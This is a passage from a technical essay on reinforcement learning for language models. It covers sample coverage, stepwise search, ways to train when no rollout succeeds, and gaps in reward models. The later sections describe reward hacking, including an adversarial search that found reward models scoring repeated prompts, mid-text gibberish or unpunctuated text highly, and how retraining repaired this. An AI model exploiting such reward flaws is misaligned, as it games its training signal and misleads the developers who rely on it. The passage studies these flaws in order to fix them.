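ignoring logarithmic factors. C doesn't appear in the number of labels, and the number of samples grows only in proportion to C, which is about the best the lower bound allows. The other factors are enormous, though. With 100 features, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the formulas give a million labels and 10^17 samples, compared with about 5 million rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run. The theorem is useful for how the costs grow, not as an estimate for a real project.

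Poor coverage also adds computation after training. The finished policy still draws samples from the base model and rejects most of them, so each answer takes on the order of C draws. A developer could avoid this by fine-tuning a model on the accepted answers, but the guarantee doesn't extend to that model.

### Why changing the objective is not enough

For linear softmax policies, the theorem by Foster and colleagues mentioned earlier limits the simpler approach of training the policy on a better objective and sampling from it directly, as XPO does. No matter how the objective is designed, such a method can't both need few labels and run in polynomial time. The theorem relies on a version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices.

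The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. Each of the puzzle's many clauses requires several variables to have particular values, and the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each informative response corresponds to a clause, and each setting of the policy's weights corresponds to an assignment of the variables. Unless the assignment satisfies a large share of the clauses, the policy almost always produces one useless response. The learner would therefore have to solve the puzzle before it could sample anything informative, and even an approximate solution is hard to compute.

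SpannerSampling draws many responses from the base model and keeps the few that are informative. It therefore doesn't need a policy that often produces informative responses, and no setting of the model's weights has to reproduce the distribution of the responses it keeps.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the gains from adding a bonus to GRPO. But it means a better-designed loss function can't be relied on to replace extra sampling. The extra samples in both results are whole answers, and a whole answer can be extremely rare even when each of its parts is fairly common.

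### Searching one step at a time

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The chance of a complete solution is 0.1^10, so a blind search takes ten billion attempts on average. If the developer can check each step and continue from the last correct one, each step takes ten tries on average, and the whole solution takes about 100.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove the same thing for a model that writes D random binary digits when the only correct string is all zeros. Generating whole strings until one is correct takes D × 2^D digits on average, compared with 2D if a checker tests each digit as it is written. For D = 20, that is about 21 million digits versus 40.

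Stepwise search replaces the whole-answer coverage ratio with a per-token one. The coverage coefficient compares how likely the target policy and the base model are to produce a complete response, and that ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. For a ten-token answer, if the target policy always picks the right token and the base model picks it 10% of the time, the ratio is 10 for each token but 10^10 for the whole answer. Foster and colleagues extend SpannerSampling to stepwise search, so the number of samples depends on the largest per-token ratio, along with a polynomial in the response length and other quantities.

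Searching step by step saves samples as well as labels, but the model must have a reasonable chance of completing every step. If nine steps each have a 10% chance of success and the tenth has a chance of one in a million, the search takes about a million tries. The search must also be able to return to an earlier point. This is easy with text, because the model can continue from a saved partial answer, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may be unable to go back.

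The hardest condition to meet is usually the one on the checker. In the analysis by Botta and colleagues, the checker accepts a partial answer only if some continuation leads to a correct result. A proof checker such as Lean does a weaker check, confirming only that each step follows from the previous ones, and a valid step may still not lead to a proof. If all ten possible steps at each point are valid but only one sequence of steps leads to the proof, checking validity rules out nothing and the search again takes ten billion attempts.

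The extended SpannerSampling algorithm doesn't need a step checker at the start. It works backwards from the end of the answer, using rewards for complete answers to learn which partial answers are promising. But it assumes that the target policy's choice of each token has the same linear form as before, which is not guaranteed even when whole-answer rewards are linear in the features. Foster and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

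*ExTra* (2026) uses saved beginnings of earlier responses in ordinary GRPO training. It has the model continue from one of them, checks the complete result, and updates the model only on the newly written part. This can produce rewards that a fresh attempt would almost never earn. But the update doesn't directly make the saved beginning more likely, so the model may still struggle to reach that point when it starts from the problem alone.

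### Checkers that make mistakes

Step checkers are often models trained on examples, and their errors accumulate. Suppose that in the ten-step problem, the checker accepts every correct step but also 1% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then correct 92% of the time, and all ten are correct in 42% of runs. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong steps, an accepted step is correct only 53% of the time, and all ten are correct in about one run in 600. That is still far better than one in ten billion without a step checker, provided that a reliable check is applied to the final answer.

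Backtracking can limit the damage. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a search that can delete its latest step as well as add a new one. The chance of adding a particular step depends on the base model's probability for that step and the checker's estimate for the resulting partial answer. The lower the checker's estimate for the current partial answer, the more likely the search is to delete the latest step.

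Backtracking helps, for example, when the checker's estimates lag one step behind, so that it detects a mistake only after the next step. By then a search that only moves forward can't correct the mistake, but a search that can backtrack can still go back and replace the faulty step.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are within a constant factor of the true values for every partial answer, and the final reward is exact, their method samples from almost exactly the target distribution. The number of moves needed to produce a complete answer then grows at most roughly as the cube of the answer's length, instead of exponentially. The condition allows large errors, but it must hold even for strange partial answers absent from the checker's training data. They also prove a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate only on average over the target policy's partial answers.

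The experiments are small and include balancing brackets in strings of 32 characters and writing test cases for a simple Python function using a model with half a billion parameters. Backtracking generally produced a better mix of correct answers but usually required more computation. The experiments did not test whether it works as well for long mathematical arguments.

### Large searches by agents

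A recent example of search is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. Willison (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or about $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes share.

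The result shows that a large search can reach an output that would probably be far too rare to expect from a single attempt. As in stepwise search, later work could start from partial results instead of producing them again. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Its staff also used the coding tool Codex to gather the most useful findings from each group and pass them on.

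Lean seems to have played a smaller part in the search. OpenAI says that after the agents found the proof, writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The proof checker made the final result trustworthy, but agents and staff had to judge for themselves which partial results were worth pursuing.

For the same reasons, the run doesn't measure the base model's coverage. A pass@k test uses one fixed model and independent attempts at the same prompt. Here the agents shared their findings, read a stored copy of the internet and ran code, and different groups received different versions of the problem. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and it switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Because the success came from this whole arrangement,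 it doesn't show how often the model would produce the proof alone.

Even 10,000 independent agents would have left the success rate very uncertain. When a search stops at its first success, on the nth independent attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.025/n to 3.7/n, so its upper end is almost 150 times its lower end.

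## What to add when no sample succeeds

When a search or training run produces no successes and more samples are unlikely to help, the developer has to add something, such as a more detailed reward, easier tasks, part of a solution or more training text. Some of these additions need only a program that checks answers, while others need someone who can already solve the problem.

### A graph task with no successes

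Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through a star-shaped graph. Ten paths, each ten nodes long, lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the node at the end of one path, and the model has to write down that path. It can reason first, but only an exactly correct path earns a reward. A model that picked a path at random and followed it without error would succeed one time in ten, so a model that never succeeds probably has trouble following paths as well as choosing one.

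They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO uses only the outcome reward.
- VinePPO completes the response several times from just before and just after each step, and scores the step by the change in success rate.
- Progress Rewards does the same, but a second model, the prover, writes the completions.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to succeed at least once in N attempts, which should encourage variety.

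None of the four methods earned a reward or solved a test problem. On a smaller graph, with three paths of three nodes, the base model started at about 20% and all four methods learned the task, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures.

VinePPO calculates its feedback on each step from the model's own successes, so a step scores zero if every completion fails both before and after it. Progress Rewards has the same problem when the prover always fails. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore gave it provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the step scores were then nonzero, but the model still learned nothing and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning became unstable because it penalises wrong responses very heavily when the chance of failure is close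 to 1.

With no change to Dr. GRPO, the model learned to solve the hard graphs when half of the training problems were easier graphs with five paths of five nodes. One of the provers, which had trained only on the easier graphs, solved about 65% of the hard ones, which indicates how much of this was transfer.

Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. When the easy graphs had two paths of five nodes, the model learned to check two paths and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. When they had five paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. A developer who tracks only the average could mistake this for progress, so plotting the reward on the hard problems separately is useful.

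It is hard to know in advance which easy problems will teach the right procedure. Mixing all three easy types with the hard graphs also worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty. This requires no solutions, but it needs extra rollouts and easier versions of the task, at least one of which the model can sometimes solve. The result fits the theory, because training on related problems raised the model's success rate on the hard ones.

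### Partial credit

If a task has no easier version, the reward can sometimes provide smaller steps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010. The model writes a program that reads a string of colours. Each instruction either removes the first colour and uses it to choose the next instruction, or adds a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept strings that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen solutions in pretraining.

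Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training it with a reward only for programs that passed every test produced no improvement. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, the model improved at first but stopped after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test, possibly because a program can pass many tests without containing the right idea. For example, a program that accepts every string passes all the tests in which it should accept.

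Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in sequence. They first rewarded the fraction of tests passed, then only complete success. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve essentially all of the test puzzles. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

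The plateau probably included some successful programs. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so 450 steps produced 345,600 programs. Even if only one in 10,000 passed every test, there would have been about 35 successes to reinforce. But training took about 466 rollouts per puzzle before the rise began, compared with about 26 per question in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run. Adding successful programs from earlier steps to the current group made the rise start earlier, though the model then took longer to converge. Also showing the model its failed tests partway through a response made the rise start earlier too, but made training less stable.

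Sun and colleagues present the result as evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen. The number of puzzles solved within 128 attempts went from none to nearly all, which refutes the claim that training can't make new solutions reachable at a fixed budget. The result is still consistent with the claim that an all-or-nothing reward needs a first success, because training with that reward alone failed, and feedback that distinguished better failures from worse ones changed the outcome. The base model's true success rate may also have been above zero. If 12,800 attempts produce no success, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 0.02%.

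Giving partial credit assumes that passing more tests means getting closer to a solution. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and then flattened, while the rate of complete success stayed at zero. A developer who sees this pattern has little reason to expect more training steps with the same reward to produce complete solutions. Programming problems often come with suitable tests, but someone would have to design the partial credit for a mathematical proof, as Clay and colleagues did by hand for their competition problem.

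### A reward after every token

The most detailed reward possible is a process reward that indicates after each token whether the response is still correct. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves that this reward removes the exponential dependence on response length that outcome rewards can have.

The learner first samples a complete response from the current policy. If the response is wrong, the learner builds another one token by token. At each position it draws candidates until the checker accepts one, on average taking half of them from the base model and half uniformly from the vocabulary. The policy then trains on the result. With L tokens per response, a vocabulary of size V, a margin γ and a target error ε, the number of reward queries is at most on the order of

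(L × min(1/Q_token(ε), V) + 1/ε) / γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Q_token is the token-level likelihood quantile. To calculate it, take each prompt's hardest token, meaning the correct token to which the base model gives the lowest probability when all earlier tokens are correct. Q_token(ε) is the likelihood quantile of these lowest probabilities.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 50%. The whole response then has a probability of about 10^−30. The factor that depends on the base model is therefore about 10^30 with outcome rewards, but only 100 × 2 = 200 with process rewards. Even if the base model is no better than random, trying every token at each position limits the factor to L × V, the response length times the vocabulary size. For answers of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, this limit is 4,096, while the factor for outcome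 rewards is about 10^193.

The saving is so large because the checker reveals almost as much as a written solution would. A learner can recover the correct response by asking about one token at a time. Accordingly, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* notes that its combination of supervised training and process rewards still doesn't outperform supervised training with an adaptive learning rate on the same number of labelled examples. The theorem shows the benefit of better feedback but doesn't remove the barrier for outcome rewards.

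It also assumes a perfect checker and only one correct response per prompt. VinePPO's step scores don't meet the first condition, because they come from the model's own completions. When a trained model provides the process reward, one sign of failure is that step scores improve while independently checked final answers do not.

Accurate step checks are possible in artificial tasks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that record every intermediate value, so a program could check each step. Adding these checks to the reward raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than those used in training. However, the model could already solve some of the training problems, so this result is about improving its reasoning, not finding a first success.

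### When easier tasks transfer

A task can be easier than the target and still teach the wrong skill. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with a sequence of related puzzles. After some basic puzzles, one model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult, but only the first model then mastered the target family, which also involves finding patterns.

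With ordinary mathematics problems, adding easier ones can even lower performance on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues tried this with 256 problems from the hard set they had used to test entropy bonuses. When they added 256 problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time, the share of hard problems solved within 16 attempts after training fell from 33% to 24%. With 1,000 easy problems, that share was 25%, and first-attempt accuracy on the hard problems dropped from 13.6% to 2.2%.

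They attribute this to ray interference, in which training favours problems that already earn rewards and slows progress on the others. In a small experiment that paired a hard problem with an easy one, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning on the hard problem, while a closely related easy problem delayed it less.

These results are consistent with the graph experiment. The hard graphs gave no reward on their own, so adding easier graphs had no progress to disrupt, and the easier graphs taught the same procedure that the hard ones required. In the mathematics experiment, the model occasionally solved the hard problems, and the easy problems competed with them for the model's capacity to change. It therefore makes sense to train briefly on the hard problems alone before adding easy ones. Easy problems can still help if the developer's goal is first-attempt accuracy, since the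 same 1,000 easy problems raised it from 49.6% to 61.9% on AIME 2025.

### Covering the parts but not the whole

Easier tasks are most promising when a hard problem consists of parts the model can already do. Suppose a solution has eight parts and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole solution about once in 15,000 attempts. If practice on the separate parts raises each rate to 60%, it completes the whole solution about once in 60 attempts.

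This calculation assumes that the model can combine the parts. It may do each part reliably but never put them in the right order, or it may lose an intermediate result. Qwen3-1.7B had this problem with five-digit strings until it was given some examples of the parts combined.

Whether skills combine without such examples varies by subject. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, using separate problems for features such as gravity, moving boxes and multiple objects. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these features, up from almost none before training. But they report weak transfer to combined skills in OMEGA, an earlier benchmark with 40 families of mathematics problems. They suggest that a programmer can often combine two simulations by merging their code, while a mathematics problem that combines two skills may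 need a new plan.

The model also reached limits in programming, where its success rate fell to single digits on the hardest versions of the simulations. It stayed near zero when the problem needed a different kind of solution, such as choosing special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. The same weakness appeared on OMEGA's mathematics problems. Practice on known skills therefore seems a poor way to find solutions that depend on a new idea.

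Developers can also create combined problems automatically. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) link two problems so that the second depends on the first. For example, if the answer to the first is 7 and the second contains the number 1, they call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model must solve the first problem to find Y, which it needs for the second. The combined problem has the same answer as the original second problem, so the existing checker still works.

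Xu and colleagues designed linked problems for prompts that have become too easy. Late in one GRPO run, the model answered about 75% of prompts correctly in every rollout, while only about 5% had no correct rollout. If a model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, all eight rollouts are correct in 66% of groups for a single problem but in only 44% of groups for the linked pair. Linking therefore produces more groups with an incorrect rollout that the model can learn from.

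For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 16.6% after training on the original problems and 18.8% after training on the same number of linked ones. A larger set of linked pairs raised it to 20.2%, and gradually moving from single problems to chains of three raised it to 26.3%. These are first-attempt results, so they don't show whether coverage grew. The method needs problems with suitable numbers and a language model to write and check the combinations. It can't help directly with a problem the model never solves, since linking that problem to another only makes it harder.

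### The beginning of a known solution

When someone has already solved the problem, a developer can show the model part of the solution. Qu and colleagues do this in POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration). For each hard problem, they take a correct solution, usually written by a person, and cut it off at several evenly spaced points. They keep the shortest beginning from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.

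Half of the training prompts contain the problem, this hint and an instruction to continue from it, while the other half contain only the problem. The model trains only on the text it writes itself, so it never learns to copy the hint.

The model must still learn to solve the problem without the hint, just as it must learn to manage without the saved beginnings of earlier responses. Suppose it reaches the key intermediate idea once in 1,000 attempts and can finish from there once in 100, so it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If practice with hints teaches it to finish from that idea half the time, it will solve the problem without a hint once in 2,000 attempts, even though it reaches the idea no more often than before. Training can then continue in the ordinary way, without hints.

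Qu and colleagues argue that the model's tendency to check its work also helps. Given a hint, the model often restates and re-examines the steps in it, so training also reinforces reasoning close to the start of the problem. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

The table shows results on the hard problems, without hints at test time:

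| Training | First attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitating complete solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating hints plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% |

Hints also largely prevented the damage from adding easy problems. Without hints, the model trained with 1,000 easy problems solved only 2.2% of the hard problems on the first attempt.

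Direct imitation did much worse, even though it used more of each solution, and it lowered first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are usually concise and leave out the trial and error that a reasoning model relies on. Qu and colleagues found that training on them for a long time made the model memorise them and left little variety for later exploration. When training stopped early, the model couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

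POPE requires a solution for each hard problem, some sampling to choose the hints, and a base model that can follow instructions and use a partial solution. If success with hints rises while success without them stays at zero, the skill isn't transferring. Qu and colleagues also expect that hints won't be enough when the model lacks knowledge needed for the rest of the solution.

The hint supplies text that the model would rarely write, so low coverage no longer limits training in the same way. The evidence that the method helps the model solve entirely new problems is weaker, because reinforcement learning without hints also solved many of them.

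### A few complete solutions

Imitation can work better with solutions written in a style that suits the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternate small amounts of imitation with reinforcement learning. In each round, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem and record how many attempts the first success takes. A teacher model then writes detailed solutions to 20 to 43 problems, including some that took more than 32 attempts and some that had no success in 256. They fine-tune the model on these solutions, then run GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. They repeat the process three times.

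Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved within 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Since the trained models left 350 unsolved, they must also have failed on 38 that the base models had solved, but the difference between 226 gained and 38 lost is far too large to be due to chance.

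The title credits the curriculum, but the experiments don't separate the order of the problems from the teacher's solutions. The order also wasn't always from easy to hard, since one model trained only on unsolved problems in the first round and on problems of every difficulty in the last. A useful control would be to fine-tune on the same solutions and then run GRPO on a fixed set of problems. The results fit the earlier finding that distillation can add solutions, and they suggest that 60 to 103 solutions per model may be enough to start the process.

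Some of the gain may also come from repairing truncated answers. One base model, which DeepSeek had distilled from its own reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt. A tight length limit could explain this surprisingly low score. For another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests, whether the model had one attempt or 256.

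Besides the teacher's solutions, the method needs up to 1.5 million samples per round to measure difficulty (three sets of 256 for each of about 1,950 training problems). It also needs a teacher that can solve the problems. If the number of unsolved training problems stops falling from one round to the next, the model is probably not learning anything general from the solutions. Over the three rounds, the number fell only from 61 to 51 for Qwen2.5-7B, but from 113 to 45 for the instruction-tuned version.

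### More training before reinforcement learning

If a model lacks basic skills or knowledge, it may have to learn them before reinforcement learning. This is hard to study in ordinary models because outsiders rarely know what their pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models (100 million parameters) only on word problems they had generated, which needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

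Reinforcement learning on problems within the pretraining range raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. But training on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the pretraining range.

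Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range of difficulty where reinforcement learning helps the edge of competence. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. The effect of difficulty would explain much of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning adds solutions, because it can add little on familiar material and has nothing to reinforce on tasks that are far too hard. The gain in pass@128 again refutes a fixed ceiling on coverage, but it depended on some initial successes.

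A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The underlying arithmetic was the same, and pretraining included only the simplest problems in the new setting. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. If the 1% refers to tokens, it amounts to 100 million of the 10 billion used in pretraining.

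Developers can supply such material through mid-training, without repeating pretraining. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of data, chosen to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, mid-training needs written solutions, but it uses much less computation per problem. Zhang, Neubig and Yue estimate that one reinforcement learning problem with six rollouts takes about as much computation as 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

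In one experiment, researchers split a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning in different proportions, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On test problems of the same length, first-attempt accuracy was highest when mid-training received 80% of the computation. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving reinforcement learning 80% worked better, and combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. A developer can therefore use a short period of mid-training to make successes common enough to learn from, then use the remaining computation for exploration. The exact proportions may not carry over to large models, whose pretraining is far more varied. If pass@k on the target problems is still zero after mid-training, the added data probably lacks a skill that those problems require.

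## What this means for gaps in a reward model's training data

Hints, easier tasks and mid-training make good answers more common, but reinforcement learning also needs a reward that scores them highly. A reward model trained on human comparisons tends to be least reliable on responses that the policy rarely produces, because those comparisons are usually between the policy's samples.

### Overrated and underrated responses

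The common remedy is the loop described earlier, in which developers sample from the current policy, label the samples, refit the reward model and retrain the policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that developers have used this loop for the Claude and Llama models and that its sampling is usually passive.

The loop is much better at finding overrated responses than underrated ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The base model gives A 90% of the time, B 9.99% and C 0.01%. The reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1. The KL penalty has β = 0.5, and people label 5,000 responses in each round.

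First suppose that C is worth 0 but the reward model scores it at 3. The closed form multiplies C's weight by exp(3/0.5), or about 403, so the retrained policy produces C 2.4% of the time, or about 120 times in the next round. If people compare the responses in random pairs, about 117 pairs will compare C with A or B. The reward model predicts that C will win 108 of these, but C wins only about 46. Refitting the reward model on these labels should correct the error.

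Now suppose C is worth 3 but the reward model scores it at 0. Training makes B more common and C slightly rarer, so the next round of 5,000 responses contains 0.3 copies of C on average. There is a 74% chance it contains none, and a single copy may hardly change the reward model.

Stronger optimisation widens the difference between the two cases:

| β | C's share if overrated | Copies in 5,000 | C's share if underrated | Copies in 5,000 |
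|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 9 | 0.0085% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 120 | 0.0061% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 5,000 | 0.0000045% | 0.0002 |

The loop would collect a few copies of the underrated response over ten rounds at β = 0.5, but it would need about 4,400 rounds to collect one at β = 0.1.

How much a policy loses by missing C also depends on β. At β = 0.5, the policy that misses C falls only 0.012 short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective, because even the best policy would rarely produce C. At β = 0.1, the shortfall is 1.3, which is more than the difference between A and B. The average reward does not reflect this loss, since the reward model scores C at 0.

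Once the reward model's score for the overrated response C drops to 0, the next policy rarely produces C, so the next batch contains almost no labels for it. A reward model refitted on that batch alone could overrate C again. This may help explain why Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the comparisons from every round, although pooling also gives the reward model more data.

### Errors that no sample reaches

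The closed form can also predict exploitation that never happens. Suppose C's base probability is 10^−12, with B making up the difference, and the reward model again overrates C at 3. With β = 0.1, the exact best policy gives C about 0.5% of the time, so the next batch would contain 24 copies. But training has to find C by sampling, and five million rollouts from the base model have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including it.

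The policy therefore doesn't exploit the error, and the labellers don't see it. The error can stay in the reward model until something makes C more common, such as a stronger search, a new kind of prompt or a later base model. If the next base model produces C once in 100,000 samples, a run of five million rollouts will produce it about 50 times, and training can then reinforce it.

This example assumes that the three responses have nothing in common. In a real model, labels on B can make the score of a similar response C more or less accurate, and training the policy on B can make C more likely even if no rollout has contained it. The loop may therefore correct the scores of some underrated responses that it never samples, but it may also lead the policy to produce overrated responses that seemed unreachable.

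### Evidence from real reward models

The best evidence that ordinary training misses many responses a reward model overrates comes from a deliberate search for them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy whose responses score highly on one reward model and very low on a second. In a synthetic test, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided labels in place of human judgement, and the search targeted a smaller reward model trained on those labels.

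For 99% of training prompts, the search found a response that the smaller model wrongly preferred. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on the smaller model's rewards for three times the training length that gave the best results. That policy produced such a response for only 8% of prompts, and many of its responses were still good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because they selected its most promising attempt out of four for each prompt, but this doesn't explain such a large difference.

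They also attacked three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the search had found a worse response in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked, compared with 18% to 24% for ordinary overtraining. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

The same work comes closest to measuring errors on unusual responses before and after a repair. In each round, the team added around 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response preferred over one found by the search, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on real preference data then kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as before.

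The repaired reward model is robust to this search, but a different search might find other errors. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because they were too similar to one another. The whole procedure used three times as much computation as standard training.

This method could also teach the reward model to score unusual but good responses too low, because it labels the search's responses as worse without asking a person. For one of the three leading models, human judges agreed that the search's response was worse in only 83% of pairs, though some of the rest may have been ties.

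There is much less evidence on underrated responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses an answer key to check two reward methods on all 25,600 answers that a small policy produced during training. Both methods undervalued correct answers, one about twice as much as the other, and the better method undervalued them by about the same amount throughout training. The comparison includes only answers the policy produced, so it doesn't cover the rarest ones, and nobody refitted the reward model between rounds. But it shows that underrating occurs in practice and that a developer can measure it.

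Wolf and colleagues refit the reward model between rounds and compared its whole distribution of scores with that of the model standing in for human judges. The mismatch shrank as the policy moved into the region covered by the latest labels, then grew as the policy moved further from the base model, with the fastest growth in the first round. This pattern fits the idea that new labels correct the reward model's errors in the region the policy has reached but leave errors beyond it. The comparison mixes common responses with rare ones and overrated responses with underrated ones, so it can't test the asymmetry directly.

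Work outside language models also suggests that labels collected as one policy trains can leave a reward model wrong about behavior they don't cover. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. By contrast, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes repaired reward functions that trained new policies to near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

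Researchers could test this directly by making a reward model overrate half of a set of response types and underrate the other half, choosing types with different base probabilities. They could then run several rounds of labelling and measure the error on each type. If the example above is a good guide, labelling should correct the scores of overrated types first, and those of rare underrated types only where they resemble common responses.

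### When fresh samples are enough

Theory helps explain what sampling from the current policy can do, but some of it concerns samples that receive no new labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO on a fixed set of comparisons with standard RLHF, in which a fixed reward model scores fresh rollouts. It distinguishes two conditions on the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the base model's. Global coverage limits this ratio for every possible policy, so the base model must give every response at least some minimum probability. Partial coverage limits it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the base model.

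DPO provably needs global coverage. In one counterexample, the base model produces two responses but never a third. DPO can fit the rewards of the first two almost perfectly and still put probability on the third. Suppose DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.01 and β is 0.1. The probabilities of those two responses are then about 10% too low, and the missing 10% goes to the third. The training data never include that response, so the loss doesn't penalize the mistake, even though it makes the KL divergence from the base model infinite.

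A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but the policy could still drift toward responses that nobody has compared. RLHF limits this drift because it samples from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those samples. Song and colleagues prove that partial coverage is enough for RLHF if the learned rewards are bounded.

The guarantee can be weak because its error bound multiplies the reward model's typical error on base-model samples by the largest ratio that partial coverage allows, which can be exponentially large. In the example with β = 0.5, overrating C by 3 adds only 0.0009 to the average squared error because C is so rare, yet training makes C 240 times as common.

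Their practical method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Unlabelled samples can therefore keep a policy closer to the region where the labels are reliable, but they can't show that the reward model is wrong about a response.

### Exploration in place of data coverage

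*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the full loop, in which people label new responses in every round. One policy, the main agent, always gives the response that looks best under the labels so far. A second policy supplies the other response in each pair, only to make the comparison informative.

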